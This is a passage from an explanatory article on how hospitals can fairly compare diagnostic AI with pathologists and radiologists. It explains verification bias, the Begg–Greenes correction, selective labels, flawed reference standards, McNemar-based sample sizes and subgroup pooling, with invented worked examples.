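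### Agreements and second opinions

The pathologists did not have to check cases on which they and the AI agreed, again to avoid delay. But both can be wrong when they agree, as with the biopsy that both had placed in Grade Group 4 and that ended in Grade Group 3. FDA warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that resolving only the disagreements cannot give valid estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Resolving them can show which reader is right more often, if a true reference standard settles each case, but not by how much. FDA recommends verifying every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, which for a prostate service could mean sending a few agreed cases a month to the panel. That sample would also show how often a second look changes a grade when the AI has not prompted it.

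The second pathologist to review a discordant case could see both the first pathologist's answer and the AI's. Browning and colleagues chose this because it resembles ordinary practice, where pathologists ask a colleague specific questions, such as whether a borderline tumor is 3+4 or 4+3. But an earlier answer can sway even an expert. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomized trial, Elmore and colleagues had skin pathologists interpret sets of 18 biopsies. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), knowing an earlier diagnosis drew the pathologists, including those who said such information did not influence them at all, away from correct answers.

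*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) provides similar evidence from routine work. It analyzed 1.1 million English mammography screens, each read by two people. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the software hid the first decision and 33% if it did not. Some centers hid the decision and others didn't, so other differences between the centers may explain part of the gap.

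A department can ask a colleague a specific question and still get an independent opinion if the colleague grades the case first, knowing only what the original pathologist knew, and then sees the question and the earlier answers. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* suggests this kind of staged review for legal disputes over pathology reports. Hiding the first answer needs little technology. The NHS breast screening system, for example, displays the word "Entered" in its place.

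### Pathologists who know the AI is coming

The second read added one cancer. The pathologist had already seen the tiny spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering IHC. Knowing that the AI would read the slide next, the pathologist locked a benign report and expected the software to flag the spot, which it did. University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) credits the AI with identifying suspicious areas that were difficult to spot, but in this case the pathologist might well have found the cancer without it.

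Knowing about the AI could also make pathologists more cautious. At site A they reported ASAP in 9.2% of second-read cases, compared with 6.0% at baseline. Browning and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, or that pathologists overthought cases for fear of looking worse than the AI. They regard such reactions as part of how people work with AI, and as something to address through training. That is fair for ordinary use, but it means that the answer a pathologist locks in is not fully independent of the AI.

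One remedy is to reveal the AI's output on only half the cases, chosen at random after the pathologist locks the report. Pathologists then couldn't rely on the AI to resolve a doubtful spot. The department could also run the AI on its baseline cases once their reports are final, since the scans already exist and the pathologists had no reason to expect a check. The department would need a plan for contacting patients if this uncovered a missed cancer.

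### Workload and the vendor

Site C gave up the second read after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long. The researchers moved it on to the concurrent read so the study could finish, which left no direct comparison between the AI and the pathologists there. Site C was the smallest of the three services, with about 400 prostate biopsies a year, and other small departments are likely to have the same difficulty. If it had put a random quarter of its cases through a second read, about 100 a year, roughly 41 would have needed adjudication at the other hospitals' rate. The cases should be chosen at random before anyone reads the slides, because busy pathologists might otherwise leave out the slow ones. The form could also be much shorter, with only the locked answer, the AI's answer, the adjudicated answer and the features that define the subgroups.

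Two of the authors worked for Paige, which developed the software. One of them helped design the study, obtain its funding, write the paper and prepare its figures and tables. Paige was the industrial partner in the grant application, and Browning and colleagues state that it took no part in the statistical analysis. That is credible because the study had public funding and an academic statistician, but choices made before the analysis, such as which disagreements count, can also favor a product.

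A public record of those choices would have helped. The study's entry in a trial registry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), was created four months after enrollment began and has no attached protocol or analysis plan. It lists tumor length and the number of involved cores among the primary outcomes, but the paper's main results cover only diagnosis and grade. A department can post its definitions and planned analysis before the first case, and limit the vendor to technical support. It can also publish an anonymous list of every discordant case, with the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. Browning and colleagues did this for the 21 changed reports, and their list shows that the AI's grade prevailed in fewer than half of the grade changes.

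## What goes wrong when only some cases are verified

Few hospitals can establish the true diagnosis for every patient. They usually have partial verification, meaning the reference standard is available for only some cases, mostly those that looked suspicious. A radiologist who calls a scan normal seldom orders a biopsy, and a pathologist who calls a slide benign seldom orders immunohistochemistry (IHC). If cases are selected for checking based on the clinician's suspicion, many of the clinician's misses are never counted.

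### How the worse reader can come out ahead

Suppose a radiologist and an AI independently read scans from 1,000 patients, and only a biopsy can show who has cancer. The counts below are invented.

| Flagged by | Patients | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Radiologist only | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| AI only | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Neither | 775 | 5 | 770 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

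The radiologist finds 80 of the 100 cancers and raises 90 false alarms. The AI finds 90 of the cancers and raises 80 false alarms, so it is the better reader on both counts.

Now suppose the hospital biopsies only the 170 patients the radiologist flagged and finds 80 cancers. The radiologist flagged all 80, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%, and the AI flagged 75, or 94%. These figures leave out the 20 cancers the radiologist missed, 15 of which the AI found. If the hospital had instead biopsied only the patients the AI flagged, the AI's apparent sensitivity would have been 100% (90 of 90) and the radiologist's 83% (75 of 90).

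Counting everyone without a biopsy as healthy makes the error harder to spot, because the resulting figures look plausible. The 15 cancers that only the AI found are counted as false alarms, and the AI's specificity appears to be 89.7%, compared with 90.2% for the radiologist. The radiologist now looks better on both measures.

In breast screening, an AI's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five English screening services. When they counted only the cancers found at that screening visit, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. This count included only women whom the staff recalled, so it left out any cancer that the staff's final decision missed. The main analysis also included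 cancers found within 39 months, and the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

Many studies lack this kind of follow-up. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, reports verification bias as their main limitation because only seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that verification bias was also the most common bias in research on thyroid nodules, where pathology results exist mainly for nodules that surgeons removed.

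### Checking everyone whom either reader flagged

The hospital can remove the radiologist's advantage by also biopsying the 55 patients whom only the AI flagged. It now finds 95 cancers. The radiologist's apparent sensitivity is 80/95, or 84%, and the AI's is 90/95, or 95%. Both figures are still too high, because nobody has found the five cancers that both readers missed. Their ratio, however, is correct. If D is the unknown total number of cancers, then:

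AI's sensitivity / radiologist's sensitivity = (90 / D) / (80 / D) = 90 / 80 = 1.125

D cancels out, so the AI finds 12.5% more cancers than the radiologist no matter how many remain hidden. The ratio of the false-positive rates, 80/90, is correct for the same reason. *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (2016) credits Schatzkin and others with this result and extends it to a measure of expected utility, which weighs benefits against harms. A hospital can therefore weigh missed cancers against false alarms without knowing D. If an AI found 10 more cancers than the radiologist and raised 60 more false alarms, it would be the better choice whenever one miss was more than six times as bad as one false alarm.

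The ratio does not show how many cancers either reader misses. If there were 45 hidden cancers instead of five, the sensitivities would be 57% and 64%, but the ratio would still be 1.125. The biostatistician Pepe compares this to a case-control study, which can estimate relative risk but not absolute risk. The ratio is enough to choose between two readers, but not to decide whether a patient whom both call healthy can safely go home.

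The cancellation also works only for counts at a fixed threshold. According to *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, a comparison of AUCs can favor the wrong test when patients with normal results on both tests get a less sensitive check than the other patients.

### Sampling the patients both readers called healthy

To estimate the number of hidden cancers, the hospital can biopsy a random 10% of the 775 patients whom neither reader flagged, and count each cancer it finds as ten. Over many samples, the estimates would average five, the correct number, but any single estimate is a multiple of ten, such as zero, ten or twenty.

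| Cancers in the sample | Chance | Estimated hidden cancers | Radiologist's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0 | 84% | 95% |
| 1 | 33% | 10 | 76% | 86% |
| 2 | 7% | 20 | 70% | 78% |
| True values | | 5 | 80% | 90% |

The hospital would most likely find no cancer in about 78 biopsies and conclude that the AI misses 5% of cancers, when it really misses 10%. The estimated specificities barely change, because a few more or fewer cancers make little difference among 900 healthy patients. The ratio of the sensitivities is 1.125 in every row.

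Few doctors would put a needle into 78 people whom both readers consider healthy. Verification is easier in biopsy reading, because the laboratory can stain tissue it already has.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Counting each sampled cancer as ten is a special case of a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It divides patients into groups by their test results and estimates the cancers in each group:

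estimated cancers = patients in the group × (cancers found / patients verified)

A reader's corrected sensitivity is the estimated number of cancers in the groups the reader flagged, divided by the estimated number in all groups. Corrected specificity is the estimated number of healthy patients in the groups the reader did not flag, divided by the estimated number of healthy patients in all groups.

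Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, applies the correction to a single test whose results happen to match those of the radiologist above: 170 positives, 80 of them diseased, and 830 negatives. Researchers verify every positive but only 83 of the negatives, and find disease in two of the 83. Among verified patients alone, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. The correction gives an estimated 830 × 2/83 = 20 diseased patients among all 830 negatives. Sensitivity then becomes 80/100, or 80%, and specificity 810/900, or 90%, which are the true values.

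That example assumes that disease was exactly as common in the sample as in the group it was drawn from. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much the corrected result can change when it isn't. In their hypothetical study of 500 people, doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those 40 have cancer and 87% if only one does. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which the true AUC was 0.750 and 10% of people were verified. The corrected AUCs mostly fell between 0.577 and 0.860, about as wide a range as a fully verified study of 100 people would give. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so they didn't reliably show how far off an estimate could be.

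The stability of a corrected sensitivity depends more on the number of misses found than on the number of patients enrolled. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no verified woman with a negative test had the disease. One such woman would have cut the figure to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 verified misses, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity by only about three points.

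With two readers, the correction uses the four groups in the first table. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended it to three prostate cancer tests: MRI, ultrasound and the PSA blood test. The study offered a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result, and 166 of the 403 men had a biopsy. Correction raised the specificity of MRI from 50.7% to 78.9% but hardly changed its sensitivity, which went from 87.5% to 87.9%.

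The stable sensitivity depends on one man's biopsy, so it offers limited reassurance. Of the 221 men with three negative results, he was the only one who had a biopsy, because separate detection software had marked something on his scan. He evidently did not have significant cancer, so the method estimated that none of the other 220 did. If his biopsy had found significant cancer, it would have estimated that they all did. The comparison between tests is more reliable. Among the men who had a biopsy, MRI flagged 14 of the 16 significant cancers and PSA flagged six, and cancers that all three tests missed would not change that ratio.

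Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation when there are several tests. This method predicts each missing diagnosis from the verified cases, fills in the gaps many times with random draws, and combines the results, including the spread between them in the stated uncertainty. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* uses multiple imputation with a good sampling plan. The researchers gave the definitive heart scan to all children who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative, then imputed the remaining diagnoses from the screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) is a tutorial on running such corrections in the statistical language R.

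### When the reason for testing is not in the record

Both methods usually assume that, among patients with the same recorded information, those who had the definitive test are as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. This is true when patients are selected for the test at random, but often false when a doctor chooses them, because the doctor may be acting on something that was never written down, such as how ill a patient looked or something heard over the phone.

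A heart study that Alonzo reanalyzes shows how much the correction depends on this assumption. Of 487 people with chest pain who had a stress ultrasound, 78 went on to have an angiogram, the reference standard for blocked arteries. Among those 78, the ultrasound's sensitivity was 74%, but after correction it was 24%. The drop comes from 28 people who had an angiogram despite a negative ultrasound, 15 of whom had the disease. The correction assumes that the same share, 54%, of all 407 people with negative results were diseased. If doctors picked those 28 because they seemed the most ill, the true share was lower and the ultrasound's sensitivity was higher than 24%. Alonzo also describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that makes no assumption about unverified patients and calculates the sensitivity for every possible number of diseased people among them. The results range from about 10%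 to 83%.

The same problem can distort a comparison between an AI and a clinician. Suppose that, of the 55 patients whom only the AI flagged, doctors biopsied the 20 who worried them most and found 12 of the group's 15 cancers. The correction would estimate 55 × 12/20 = 33 cancers in this group. That would credit the AI with finding 108 cancers, more than the total among the 1,000 patients. Counting the 35 patients without a biopsy as healthy would credit it with 87. The AI actually flagged 90, which is between the two estimates. A hospital that reports both at least shows how much the result depends on the patients it didn't biopsy.

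Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, just as a hospital learns whether a patient has cancer only if a doctor orders the biopsy. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it further in 2018. The 2017 paper proposes a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. In a hospital, the analyst could start with the biopsies ordered by the most lenient doctor and let the AI cancel those it considers least necessary until the number left matches a stricter colleague's total. If the remaining biopsies find more cancers than the colleague's, the AI has chosen better. The comparison is fair only if the two doctors see similar patients.

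Contraction cannot help with patients whom no doctor would test. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections need every case to have some chance of verification, and that cases people find obvious may have none. If every pathologist dismisses a certain pattern as benign without staining it, no weighting of the stained slides can show whether they are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results, instead of one number, when unrecorded information influences which cases are verified.

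When doctors choose whom to test for reasons missing from the data, an AI trained on the tested patients can rank higher-risk untested patients below lower-risk ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. That label existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterization, in which a thin tube is passed through a blood vessel to the heart. Among these patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then tested whether the models' scores predicted major cardiac events within 30 days in emergency patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing,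 so patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower scores than those who did not.

The proposed explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease among catheterized patients. A model given only the ECG learns that link, even though a normal ECG is a good sign in everyone else.

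A further experiment by Schubert and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained separate models on different heart conditions at a Chinese hospital and evaluated them on the same untested emergency patients. The AUC was 0.709 for the model trained on acutely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, and 0.310 for the model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't. Cardiac events are only a rough stand-in for missed heart disease, but both models were evaluated on that outcome, so the choice of outcome alone can't explain the gap. In the researchers' simulations, weighting patients by the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal. Weighting that also used information that only the doctors had did prevent it, but a hospital could do this only if somebody had recorded that information.

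For a local comparison, the easiest safeguard is a field on the order form for the doctor's reason for wanting the test, such as "AI flag", "patient looked unwell" or "random check". An analyst can correct only for reasons that were recorded.

### When the reference standard is itself an opinion

Verifying every case does not help if the reference standard shares one reader's mistakes. Suppose a pathologist labels 1,000 slides as benign or malignant and gets 100 wrong. An AI that was right about every slide would agree with 900 of the labels and score 90%. Now suppose a colleague also gets 100 slides wrong, 60 of them the same ones. The colleague would agree with the labels on those 60 slides and on the 860 that both pathologists got right, and so would score 92%, higher than the AI that made no mistakes.

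An AI trained on a pathologist's labels has little chance of looking better than the pathologist. It may learn the pathologist's consistent mistakes as if they were correct. It may also average out the scattered ones and become more accurate than the pathologist, but a test against the same pathologist's labels would count each improvement as an error. Using labels from several pathologists cancels out some of the scattered mistakes but not the ones the profession shares. It also helps less if each pathologist knows the earlier answers, because those answers can sway them, as they did the skin pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' trial. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* found that most of the studies it reviewed judged the AI against people looking through microscopes, which it notes can make the AI look either better or worse than it is.

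In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe this difficulty at a US hospital. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 physicians with management roles in a radiology department who were evaluating five AI tools. Developers had reported high accuracy for every tool, measured against experts' labels, but none met the physicians' expectations when the department tried them.

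One of the tools estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Radiologists do this by comparing the X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist can give different answers on different days. No further test can show which answer is right. Another tool marked suspicious areas on a single mammogram and classified them as malignant or benign. A biopsy can check that answer, but a radiologist making this decision would also use other information about the patient. The physicians came to question how certain the experts' labels were when they looked for the cause of the poor results.

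The study covered one department and the tools it examined are now old, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of current products. The questions the physicians learned to ask are still useful: who supplied the labels, what information those people had, and whether a later test confirmed their answers. Testing an AI by how often it agrees with the hospital's own radiologists still compares it with expert opinion, only with local experts in place of the developer's.

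Judging an AI by what later happened to the patient avoids relying on expert opinion, but it can change which AI ranks highest. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In one study of migrants, Lunit ranked highest when the reference standard was a laboratory test for the bacteria, while CAD4TB ranked highest when it was an expert's opinion that the X-ray looked abnormal. Neither ranking is wrong, but a clinic deciding whom to treat for tuberculosis needs the first, while one deciding which X-rays an expert should see might prefer the second.

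Laboratory tests miss disease too. In a study of people who shared a home with a tuberculosis patient, the routine test of a single sputum sample found only seven of the 23 cases present at the start. More than 30% of people with a high AI score and a negative first test turned out to have tuberculosis after more samples or follow-up. A study that relied on the first test alone would have counted those correct AI results as false positives.

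Follow-up has the opposite weakness, because some of the disease it finds was not visible when the readers gave their answers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports on 46 breast cancers that appeared between screening visits. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier images judged that the screening had missed eight of them (17%) and that 19 (41%) had not been visible. An AI had marked the correct spot in 16 cases and a wrong spot in 11. If a study counted only whether the AI flagged the woman, all 27 would count as detections. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 25% of the cancers that appeared between visits, but it marked the lesion itself in only 58% of those. The AI's lead over the human reader may therefore overstate how many more cancers it would find in practice, since a radiologist directed to the wrong spot might send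 the woman home.

Outcomes are even harder to use for grading. If a man with Grade Group 3 cancer stays well after treatment, the original grade may have been too high, or the treatment may have worked.

### How uneven testing creates a false boundary

When doctors test some groups of patients more readily than others, partial verification can create a false difference between subgroups. Suppose the table of 1,000 patients applies separately to younger and older patients, so the AI finds 90 of 100 cancers in each group and the radiologist finds 80. Doctors biopsy everyone the radiologist flagged. Of the 55 patients in each group flagged only by the AI, they biopsy 80% of the younger ones but 20% of the older ones, perhaps because older patients are frailer. On average, those biopsies find 12 of the 15 cancers among the younger patients and three of the 15 among the older ones.

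| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cancers that the radiologist flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Confirmed cancers that the AI flagged | 87 | 78 |
| Radiologist's apparent sensitivity | 87% | 96% |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 95% | 94% |

A hospital that relied on this table would follow the AI for younger patients and the radiologist for older ones. It would then miss cancers that the AI had found in older patients. Collecting more cases would not help, because the same pattern of biopsies would produce the same false difference and make it look more certain.

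The hospital can spot the problem by listing, for each subgroup, the share of patients it verified among those flagged by both readers, by one and by neither. If doctors chose whom to biopsy without regard to risk, the correction repairs the estimates, giving 15 for both groups (12 / 0.8 and 3 / 0.2). The older group's estimate is much less reliable, because each cancer found there counts as five. If doctors instead biopsied only the older patients who looked worst, the correction would exaggerate the AI's lead in that group.

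Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term disparate censorship for differences in testing rates between patient groups, and focus mainly on how these differences affect training. Developers often label patients without a test result as healthy, so if doctors test one group less often than equally sick patients in another, more of its sick patients are wrongly labelled healthy. A model trained on those labels may perform worse for that group, and, as in the dispute over chest X-rays, evaluating it on labels from the same source may hide the harm.

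Loss to follow-up can have a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, ethnicity or deprivation. But they left out most women without a later screening visit, because they could not confirm that these women were free of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances kept them from attending regularly. The result therefore applies mainly to women who came back, and the AI could compare differently with the human reader among those who didn't.

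## How many verified cases are needed, and which to verify

Even when a hospital verifies a representative sample of its cases, the sample may be too small to show whether the AI or the clinician is better. The problem is worst in rare subgroups, which are often the ones clinicians most want to know about. The number of cases needed depends mainly on how often the two disagree.

### Only disagreements separate the readers

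When both readers see the same cases, a case changes the difference between their scores only if exactly one of them gets it right. On a yes-or-no question, these are the discordant cases, where the readers disagree. In grading, the readers can also disagree and both be wrong, and those cases don't help show who is right more often.

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of informative case. If b is the number that only the AI gets right and c is the number that only the clinician gets right, the test statistic is:

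χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Operating with Data* explains that an ordinary chi-squared test would be wrong here because it doesn't account for both results coming from the same patient.

In the previous section's invented group of 1,000 patients, the AI found 15 cancers that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist found five that the AI missed, so χ² is 100/20 = 5. Among the healthy patients, the radiologist raised 50 false alarms that the AI did not, and the AI raised 40 that the radiologist did not, so χ² is 100/90 = 1.1. Even with all 1,000 patients verified, the hospital could conclude that the AI finds more cancers but not that it raises fewer false alarms.

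With only a few discordant cases, an exact version of the test is safer. It assumes that the AI and the clinician are equally likely to be right in each one. If the AI is right in all five of five cases, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.3%, and if it is right in all six of six, the p-value is 3.1%. A subgroup with fewer than six discordant cases therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 5% level, even if the same reader is right in all of them.

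### The sample-size formula

Let p₁ be the share of all cases that only the AI gets right and p₂ the share that only the clinician gets right. The number of verified cases needed is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.84 × √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental trial protocol, gives the formula for any level and power.

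Suppose the AI and the clinician disagree on 8% of cases, with the AI right in 5.5% and the clinician in 2.5%. The formula gives about 700 cases, and the two would disagree on about 56 of them. If the comparison concerns a subgroup that makes up 5% of the caseload, the hospital needs about 14,000 cases to find 700 in that subgroup. A pathologist who reads 30 biopsies a month would take nearly 39 years to read that many.

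The number of verified cases needed depends heavily on how much the AI's and the clinician's mistakes overlap. If the AI is right 97% of the time and the clinician 94%, the share of discordant cases, where only one of them is right, could be as low as 3% if the clinician also misreads every case the AI misreads, and would be 8.6% if their mistakes were unrelated. Detecting the three-point difference takes about 260 cases if 3% are discordant and 750 if 8.6% are. A department can count disagreements during the first few months, before anyone knows who was right, and then recalculate the number needed. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* presents a method for updating the target partway through a study.

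When comparing sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease, so the hospital has to divide it by prevalence to get the total number of patients, as *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* does. If 30% of biopsies contain cancer, finding 700 cancers takes about 2,300 biopsies.

Small pilots are a weak basis for these calculations. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used a pilot of 30 cases to plan a comparison of AI diagnoses in an emergency intensive care unit. In seven cases only one model was right, and in four only the other was, so their accuracy differed by 10 percentage points. The paper nevertheless assumed a difference of 18 points and calculated a minimum of 156 cases. With a difference of 10 points and the same strict significance level, the formula gives about 440.

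### When the AI has made no errors yet

Suppose a pathologist checks the AI on 30 biopsies from hormone-treated men and finds no errors. Its true error rate in that group could still be about 10%, since an AI with that rate has a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right. By the rule of three, after n cases without an error, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. The three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

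For missed cancers, n is the number of verified cancers. If only nine of the 30 biopsies contained cancer and the AI caught all nine, it could still be missing up to 28% of cancers (using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for numbers this small).

### Testing many groups

If a hospital tests 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level, and the AI and the clinician are equally good in all of them, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test would use 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. It also raises the number of cases needed in the worked example from about 700 to about 1,320 per subgroup, which is a good reason to test only a few subgroups.

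Small subgroups can also exaggerate real differences. A subgroup might have 100 verified cases, eight of them discordant, and the same true AI lead of three points as before. The exact test would be significant only if either the AI or the clinician were right in all eight, because a seven-to-one split has a p-value of 7%. The AI would be right in all eight about 5% of the time, and the hospital would then report a lead of eight points. People who see only the significant subgroups will therefore overestimate how much the AI and the clinician differ.

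*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) proposes an audit of clinical AI in which the subgroups are specified in advance and the results are corrected for the number of tests. If the audit flags a group, the hospital can collect more data, restrict the AI's use in that group, or, as an interim measure, adjust the group's estimate using data from other groups. The audit's measure of vulnerability ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at each hospital.

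### Pulling small groups toward the average

If the AI is right in 9 of 12 cases in a subgroup, its observed accuracy is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. If its accuracy across all cases is 92%, the lower figure in the subgroup may be due to chance. Partial pooling combines the two figures and gives the subgroup's results more weight as its cases accumulate.

The beta-binomial model does this by treating the overall rate as a set of earlier cases. Suppose the hospital decides that the overall rate should count as much as 50 cases, 46 of them right. After adding the subgroup's 12 cases, the estimate is:

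(46 + 9) / (50 + 12) = 55/62 = 89%

Counting the overall rate as 50 cases assumes that the subgroups' true accuracies typically lie within about four points of 92%. If they typically differed from it by about 10 points, the overall rate should count as only about six cases, and the estimate would be 81%. The hospital can roughly estimate the spread from its larger subgroups.

Pooling hides a real failure when the AI does much worse in one group than in the others. Suppose the AI's true accuracy in this subgroup is 75% and the pathologist's is 85%. After 12 verified cases, the pooled estimate of the AI's accuracy would be 89%, and the hospital would wrongly choose the AI over the pathologist. After 120 cases with 90 right, the estimate would be 136/170 = 80%, still too high but low enough for the hospital to choose the pathologist.

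If the hospital has a specific reason to expect the AI to do worse on a group, such as a treatment that was absent from its training data, it shouldn't pull that group's estimate toward the overall rate. It could pool the group with similar ones instead, and it should report the raw counts beside the estimate either way. Simulations of school test results in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) illustrate the risk of pooling too strongly. Strong pooling did well in the smallest groups largely because the simulation had set their true averages near the overall average. For somewhat larger groups whose true averages did differ, a method that adjusted the amount of pooling was more accurate.

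Drug trials have the same difficulty with patient subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance has also proposed pooling and cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooling can predict results better than standard methods.

### How much data the newer methods save

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, show that even a large dataset can contain very few patients from a specific subgroup. Of the 5,000 diabetes patients in their test set, 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Their method fits one regression to all the groups, so an estimate for those six women also draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over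 80. A penalty on the regression's coefficients controls how far a group's estimate can depart from the average.

The estimates were much more accurate than separate averages, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. But the confidence intervals were at most 20% narrower, a reduction that would otherwise take about 56% more cases. For the AI's rate of missed readmissions, the intervals were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues considered the data inconclusive and warned against reading them as proof of equal performance.

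*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) can also use results from other organizations that run the same AI. It builds each group's estimate from an overall effect, effects for attributes such as age and sex, and an effect for the particular combination of attributes. It uses the data to decide how strongly to shrink each effect. The method needs only the number of cases and the average result in each group, so hospitals could take part without sharing patient records.

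In a test on US census data, this sharing roughly halved the typical error of the subgroup estimates. Halving the error of a simple average would take about four times as many cases, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. In a speech-recognition test, sharing cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But the method made estimates worse in two of the 50 states and territories, and Khodak and colleagues warn that it makes groups look more alike than they are.

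Pooling works better with extra information about the cases. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question after grading a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. Pulling the estimates toward the overall average barely helped. When they also used the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly, and grouped related types together, the typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9. Grading nearly twice as many questions would have reduced the error by a similar amount.

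A hospital could use the AI's own confidence score in this way, since the software produces one for every case, verified or not. But none of these experiments compared a diagnostic AI with clinicians, so the savings in a pathology department could be smaller.

### Which cases to verify

Besides the discordant cases and a random sample of agreements, a department may want to verify extra cases from a rare group. Here is one possible plan for a department that reads 3,000 biopsies a year, with 8% discordant and 5% from hormone-treated men:

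| Biopsies | Number a year | Number verified |
|---|---|---|
| All discordant cases | 240 | 240 |
| Agreements, hormone-treated men | 138 | 69 (one in two) |
| Agreements, all other men | 2,622 | 87 (one in 30) |

The plan covers 396 cases, or 13% of the caseload, and weighting each verified case by the number it represents keeps the overall estimates unbiased. Even if the 87 agreements from other men contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.4% by the rule of three, or about 90 shared mistakes a year. Only about 12 discordant cases a year would come from hormone-treated men, so collecting 56 would take almost five years.

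The sample of agreements has to be random. Cases that someone complains about or brings to a meeting are useful for finding a problem but not for estimating how common it is. Kawano and colleagues tested this with user ratings of language models, sampling rejected answers about twice as often as the others. Treating the sample as random biased the estimates, and collecting more ratings did not help. The 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

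A department can favor informative cases without losing this protection, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) base that chance on how unsure an AI is about the case, and they set the chances to make the final estimate as precise as possible. They used 19,596 chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart was in patients above and below 40. Their method was as precise as a random sample with nearly three times as many expert labels.

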